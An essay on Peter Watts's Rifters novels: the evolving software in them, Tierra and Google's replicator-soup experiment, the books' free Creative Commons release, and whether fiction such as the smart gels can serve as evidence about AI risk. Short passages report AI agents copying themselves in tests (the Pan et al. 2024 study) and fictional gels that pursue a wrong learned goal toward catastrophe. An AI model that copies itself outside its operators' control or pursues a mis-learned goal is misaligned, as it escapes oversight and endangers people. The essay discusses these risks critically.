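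By that stage somebody has also cut North America's part of the network off from the rest, "like a tumor", but only after the continent has fallen. In *Maelstrom*, Watts had explained that no one would pull the plug on the network "over a case of pinworms" because civilisation had lived inside it for over a century.

### Core War and Tierra

Watts named two of his sources in the novel's history of the network. One, Core War, is a programming game that the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced to readers of *Scientific American* in 1984. Each player writes a small program meant to crash the opponents' programs. The programs share one block of memory and take turns executing an instruction. The simplest, the Imp, is a single instruction that repeatedly copies itself into the next memory cell. Core War programs fight as the programs in the novel do, but they don't evolve, because the players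 design them.

The novel's evolving code draws on Tierra, a simulation that Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had worked in tropical rainforests, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions, released it into a simulated computer and let random errors alter its descendants. When memory filled up, a routine called the reaper killed the oldest programs first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Soon parasites of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Then hosts evolved that the parasites could not exploit.

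Ray had to design a special machine language to get these results. In ordinary machine code, a random change is much more likely to break a program than to improve it. He used a small set of instructions and let programs find one another's code by matching patterns instead of exact addresses, so that more random changes left a program working. Tierra also allowed programs to read and run their neighbours' code but not to overwrite it. Its parasites are therefore realistic ancestors for the virus inside 94, but its rule against overwriting would have stopped the predator.

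In both Tierra and *Maelstrom*, a human provides the first program that can copy itself. Watts later called this origin in his novel "essentially supernatural", because the programmers act as a god who gives the creatures their genes. He had never considered that code might learn to reproduce on its own.

### Replicators out of noise

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala, Evans and colleagues at Google showed that it can in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a digital soup with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program. The main language they used was an extension of Brainfuck, which is deliberately awkward and can do no arithmetic except add or subtract one. The extended language has ten commands, and nearly all the other 246 possible byte values count as data. A random string therefore contains two or three commands on average and does almost nothing.

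In the experiment, the computer repeatedly picks two strings, joins them end to end and runs the result, which can read and rewrite its own bytes. Then it cuts the result in half and returns both pieces to the soup. If the code in one half happens to copy itself over the other half, it replaces a competitor with a second copy of itself, even though nobody scores the strings or selects the good ones.

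Little happens for a long time, but in about 40 per cent of runs a replicator appears within 16,000 rounds and quickly takes over. The team detected takeovers by measuring high-order entropy, which is the variety of the soup's individual bytes minus the compressed size of the whole soup, both in bits per byte. This is near zero for random noise, which is varied but incompressible. It jumps when copies fill the soup, because the soup then compresses very well even though it can still contain many different bytes.

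Replicators also arose without any random mutation, because programs that rewrite themselves and each other produce enough variation. Later they competed for space and changed their methods of copying. Watts particularly liked their version of junk DNA, a long stretch of useless code that many replicators had in front of a short working part. A program that starts running halfway through the working part will usually fail. The padding makes such a start less likely, but it also reduces the number of copies.

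The team obtained replicators in several other languages, including the instruction sets of two early microprocessors, but not in SUBLEQ. That language has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. The team suggested that a replicator in SUBLEQ would have to be much longer than the ones they had found, and so much less likely to appear. They have no general theory of which languages will produce replicators.

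Watts was excited by the work but noticed a tension in it. Mutation seemed to make replicators appear sooner, yet higher mutation rates went with a slower rise in complexity. The two results are compatible, because random changes can break working replicators only once the soup contains some. Agüera y Arcas later argued in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that complexity grows mainly when simpler replicators merge into larger ones, and that mutation matters less. Anemone, a single entity made of many programs, would fit that theory.

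### Why the internet has stayed tame

Watts has long watched for real versions of the novel's wildlife. In December 2005 he promised readers of his newscrawl, *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons* (2005), some news about "viral Internet protocols" that reminded him of the novel, then put it off because he hadn't read the paper. In the later essay he admits he is surprised, even a little disappointed, that evolving code has not overrun the internet.

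Watts suggests that criminals avoid evolving code because they want software they can control. A program that steals credit card numbers makes money only while it sends them back to the thief, and one that evolves may stop sending them. This doesn't explain why vandals haven't released evolving code simply to cause havoc, and Watts is puzzled that nobody has.

The fragility that Ray had to design around is probably a large part of the answer. Two unrelated stretches of ordinary software will almost never work after randomly exchanging code, and 94 is about 1.5 million times as long as a string in the Google soup. Real polymorphic viruses do vary, and some variants escape detection, but many generate a new disguise with every copy. Their copies don't inherit a successful disguise, so selection can't build on it.

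The Google result prompted the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder to speculate about wildlife emerging from internet noise, and Watts ends his essay hoping that the internet may burn after all. But the soup in Google's experiment runs every random byte as code and lets every program overwrite its partner. Modern operating systems try to prevent both, by refusing to execute data and by keeping programs out of each other's memory. Noise on a real network mostly sits in files or gets thrown away. Before the novel's events could happen, engineers would have to give up those protections, perhaps for the sake of the datahounds.

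Current AI agents are far more capable than anything in the soup, and they can already copy themselves in tests. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Pan, Dai, Fan and Yang reported that agents built on two openly available language models created a separate running copy of themselves in 50 per cent of trials with one model and 90 per cent with the other. Copying alone doesn't amount to selection, though. Suppose a developer tests a thousand agents that can leave one another messages on a shared board. There would be variation, since the agents would see different things and try different approaches. Inheritance would be weak, because agents could adopt ideas from the board but would not pass them to offspring. The third condition would be missing, because the developer, not the agents' success, would determine how many of them ran. The closest thing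 to wildlife would be the text on the board, where a message that got more agents to repeat it would spread at the expense of the others, much as Murphy's junk meme spread among the gels.

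## The free release and the novel's readers in AI

In July 2005 Watts put *Maelstrom* on his website, together with *Starfish*, under a licence that lets anyone copy it. The licence came from Creative Commons, an organisation that writes standard terms for authors who want the public to share their work. Boing Boing (2005), a group blog about technology and culture, announced the release on 24 July. It praised Watts for "a credible account of the co-evolution of human and computer viruses" and reported that fans were already converting the files for pocket computers. Watts had promised that *βehemoth* would follow.

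Giving novels away was still unusual. In a discussion on the community site MetaFilter the next day, *Geothermals make me sleepy* (2005), one reader asked whether any author without an established name had tried it. The novelist John Scalzi pointed to Cory Doctorow, who had used the same kind of licence for his first novel. Another commenter, with fifteen years in publishing, agreed with Doctorow that obscurity is a greater threat to most authors than piracy.

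### What the licence allows

The free e-book catalogue Unglue.it lists the Internet Archive's copies of *Maelstrom* as CC BY-NC-SA (attribution, non-commercial, share-alike). Watts prints version 2.5 of that licence in full at the back of the free *βehemoth*. The licence lets anyone copy, distribute and perform the book, and make new works from it, anywhere in the world without paying.

A reader who translates the novel into Finnish may post the translation online, but she must credit Watts, say that it is a translation of his book, and release it under the same terms, so that others may copy and improve it. She may not sell it or add copy protection that would stop people from using those rights. Swapping files doesn't count as commercial use if nobody pays. Watts could stop distributing the novel himself, but he could not revoke the licence for people who had kept to its terms.

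On his download page, *The Backlist*, Watts reduces all this to two constraints. Readers may not use the books commercially, and he asks them not to edit his prose without permission, because he "put all these words in a specific order for a reason." The second constraint is a request, since the licence allows abridgements and other altered versions as derivative works if whoever makes them follows the other rules. Watts was more relaxed about his characters and setting, and at the release in 2005 he invited readers to use them in their own stories or role-playing games.

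### Why he gave the books away

Watts explained his reasons for free releases most fully when writing about other books. In the author's note to the free *βehemoth*, dated 2007, he is pleased to reunite a novel that Tor had split in two. One reviewer had called it the capstone of a major work and another had called it horrific porn, and he says readers can at last decide for themselves, using "complete data". That can't have been his reason for releasing *Maelstrom*, which Tor published in one volume. *Maelstrom* was almost four years old, and he probably hoped to find new readers, as people on MetaFilter assumed.

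Watts later claimed that free release saved his career, but he was talking about *Blindsight*, published in October 2006. His posts in *No Moods, Ads, or Cutesy Fucking Icons* from that time describe what happened. Tor printed 3,700 copies, and one of the two big American bookshop chains ordered none. Watts, furious that people couldn't buy the book, put the whole text online on 11 December. Two days later he reported that its Amazon figures had dropped sharply. By 16 December, after Doctorow, Scalzi and the editor Kathryn Cramer had publicised the free edition, the figures had returned to about their level at publication. On 21 December he announced a second printing of a thousand copies.

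Watts admitted he could not prove the free edition had caused the recovery, though he thought a coincidence unlikely. Christmas was coming, and three popular bloggers had just recommended the book. The second printing is weaker evidence still, because Tor had promised one in late November, before the free release, and then wavered. Watts's later accounts were more confident. In 2009 he wrote that the release had rescued *Blindsight* from oblivion, and in 2014 he said sales had tripled within a week.

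The *Blindsight* release brought some readers to the trilogy. In January 2007 Watts was pleased that people were reporting typos in *Starfish* too. Readers also wanted to pay him for books they had already downloaded, which he had thought would never happen. He joked that natural selection would eliminate such altruists within five or six generations.

Nobody has a full count of *Maelstrom*'s free readers. Unglue.it reports 2,604 downloads, of which 1,149 were EPUBs, 777 were PDFs and 678 were Mobi files. It counts only downloads that began with a link on its own site, so the total leaves out downloads from Watts's website and the other free editions that MobileRead's wiki lists, from Feedbooks and for Sony's e-readers. One person may also have downloaded several formats.

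### Who in AI has read it

In his essay on Google's digital soup, published on No Moods, Ads or Cutesy Fucking Icons, Watts writes that *Maelstrom* seems to have been more influential among people in AI and computer science than *Starfish* was among marine biologists, but he doesn't name anyone it influenced. The comparison may not amount to much, since he doesn't say that marine biologists took any notice of *Starfish*. He also says he knows "next to nothing" about AI and computer science, so he is not well placed to judge the novel's influence there.

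There is little public evidence of such influence. AI researchers may well have read the novel, particularly after a technology blog told its readers where to get it free, but it is hard to find people who write about AI risk discussing it at length. The clearest trace is of *Starfish*, on a page that warns against cautionary tales.

That page is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the pseudonymous essayist and researcher Gwern Branwen. It investigates a story that computer scientists have told for decades, in which the army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network does perfectly, but then somebody realises that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so it has learned to recognise the weather. In other versions the tanks were photographed in sunshine, or the network learned the time of day or how the film was developed.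 Gwern traced the story back to 1992, found two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and concluded that the events probably never happened. The story seems to have grown out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers he was asking about had prepared their photographs in a way that ruled the problem out.

The bibliography of Gwern's page lists the chapter "Bulrushes" from *Starfish* among versions of the tank story from the late 1990s. Gwern is presumably citing the London subway gel that watched a clock, a similar story in which people die. Watts's characters also pass it on as hearsay. The same bibliography lists the paper with the CoinRun experiment, a documented case of the kind Gwern would rather people used.

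Smart gels are the main subject of *Autonomous AI Beyond Human Values*, an unsigned entry in the Urubos catalogue that applies them to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The entry rightly presents the gels as an example of opaque learning and of a proxy that fails. They are a less apt example of specification gaming, which the entry also cites. In specification gaming, a system scores well on a badly written objective without doing what its designers wanted, but the gels' trainers rewarded the right answers. The entry also goes too far in saying that nobody can audit a gel's values, since Murphy has a workable test.

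An unsigned catalogue entry and a citation in a long bibliography show that people have found the gels useful for explaining a problem, but they don't amount to a tradition of using the novel in AI research. People disagree about whether anyone should use a story for such explanations.

### Can a story count as evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, objected in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) to treating fiction such as *The Terminator* as a past case to learn from. A novelist decides what happens, so the events of a novel are not evidence of how often such things happen. Remembering that a story is invented only partly helps, because people still start from the picture it gave them and adjust too little.

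Detail makes this worse. For the gel to endanger the world, suppose that six things must happen:

1. Gels learn to favour simplicity.
2. The consortium picks an affected gel.
3. It gives that gel control of a bomb.
4. The microbe looks simpler to the gel than the biosphere does.
5. The gel acts on its preference instead of merely having one.
6. Nobody stops it in time.

If each of the six steps has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 1 in 64, about 1.6 per cent. The even odds are made up, but the combined chance would shrink with every step that isn't certain. Readers nevertheless tend to find a story more plausible as it gains detail, because each detail makes it easier to picture. The numbers in the novels also make the story seem more plausible. Watts made up the gel's odds on ßehemoth, but they sound like the result of a simulation.

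*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the *SFRA Review*, goes further and asks whether science fiction is sometimes an especially bad setting for critical thinking about AI. It focuses on fiction from roughly the past decade, but the gels give some reason for the same worry. The article suggests thinking of machine learning as applied statistics. Watts tells part of *Starfish* from a gel's point of view, which invites readers to imagine a creature that is fond of microbes, when the error could begin with just a rule that fits the training data too loosely.

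The gels are a useful example because a story can make a mechanism easy to grasp, and readers can then check the mechanism without trusting the author. The argument about rules that agree on every training case doesn't depend on the novel. A story can make someone consider that a system with a perfect record might have learned the wrong rule, but finding out how often real systems go wrong in this way requires experiments.

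Yudkowsky himself used a story like this in 2008, a year after his essay. He told the tale of the tanks to explain a basic problem in machine learning, and warned readers that it "might or might not be fact". That seems fair, because the lesson about training data doesn't depend on whether the army ever photographed any tanks. Gwern's more practical objection is that the legend exaggerates how much trouble this sort of bias causes and distracts from larger risks, such as powerful systems that pursue the wrong goals. By that standard, the story of the gel at the vent is better for teaching than the London one, because the gel at the vent pursues a wrong goal.

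True stories can also turn into legends. Gwern's page describes a network that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow in the picture. Its makers had deliberately trained it badly to test whether people would notice the fault when shown what the network was relying on. In 2017 the writer Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as an accident. His version was presented as fact, whereas *Maelstrom* is labelled as a novel on its cover.

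In the notes to *βehemoth*, Watts also gives readers sources they can check. He cites papers on digital organisms from *Nature* and other journals, and points to free software for breeding such organisms at home. For the gels, he cites a 2003 newspaper report on rat neurons controlling a robot. That report supports the idea that cultured neurons can run machines, but it doesn't show that such neurons would come to prefer simple things. He compares the third book's wild code to insect pests that become worse once people start spraying them, but warns that he is working from memories of a graduate course.

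### Life as code

Most of these readers treat the trilogy as a warning. The MobileRead reviewer Carandol ranks *Maelstrom* with John Brunner's novels as a book about "the way the world could go if we don't pay attention." The literary scholar B. Eldridge reads the trilogy differently in *A Maelstrom of Replication*, a chapter in a 2019 collection on Canadian science fiction, fantasy and horror. Eldridge argues that the books attack the assumption that life must be based on organic chemistry, and treat life as nothing more than an expression of code. On this reading, an ancient microbe and evolved software compete with humans on equal terms, and the line between the biological and the technological is a human invention.

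The novel supports Eldridge well. In the passage on the network's history, Watts writes that "Carbon's just fashion" and that what matters is the pattern. The chapter about the 94-megabyte program has no human characters, and a reader who looks there for a lesson in software safety will miss most of it. In his notes to *βehemoth*, Watts similarly describes Anemone as a "consensus superorganism" that used the legend of Lenie Clarke as a reproductive strategy. This also confirms that her name spread because it helped the code copy itself, though Watts doesn't say in the notes what part the gels played.

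If ßehemoth is just another piece of successful code, its victory is a disaster only for the life it replaces. The gel reaches a similar position by accident, when it compares two systems without knowing that its makers belong to one of them. But the gel is hard to fit into Eldridge's scheme, because it doesn't reproduce. People grew it, trained it and connected it to a bomb, and a theory of life as code does little to explain why they thought that was safe.
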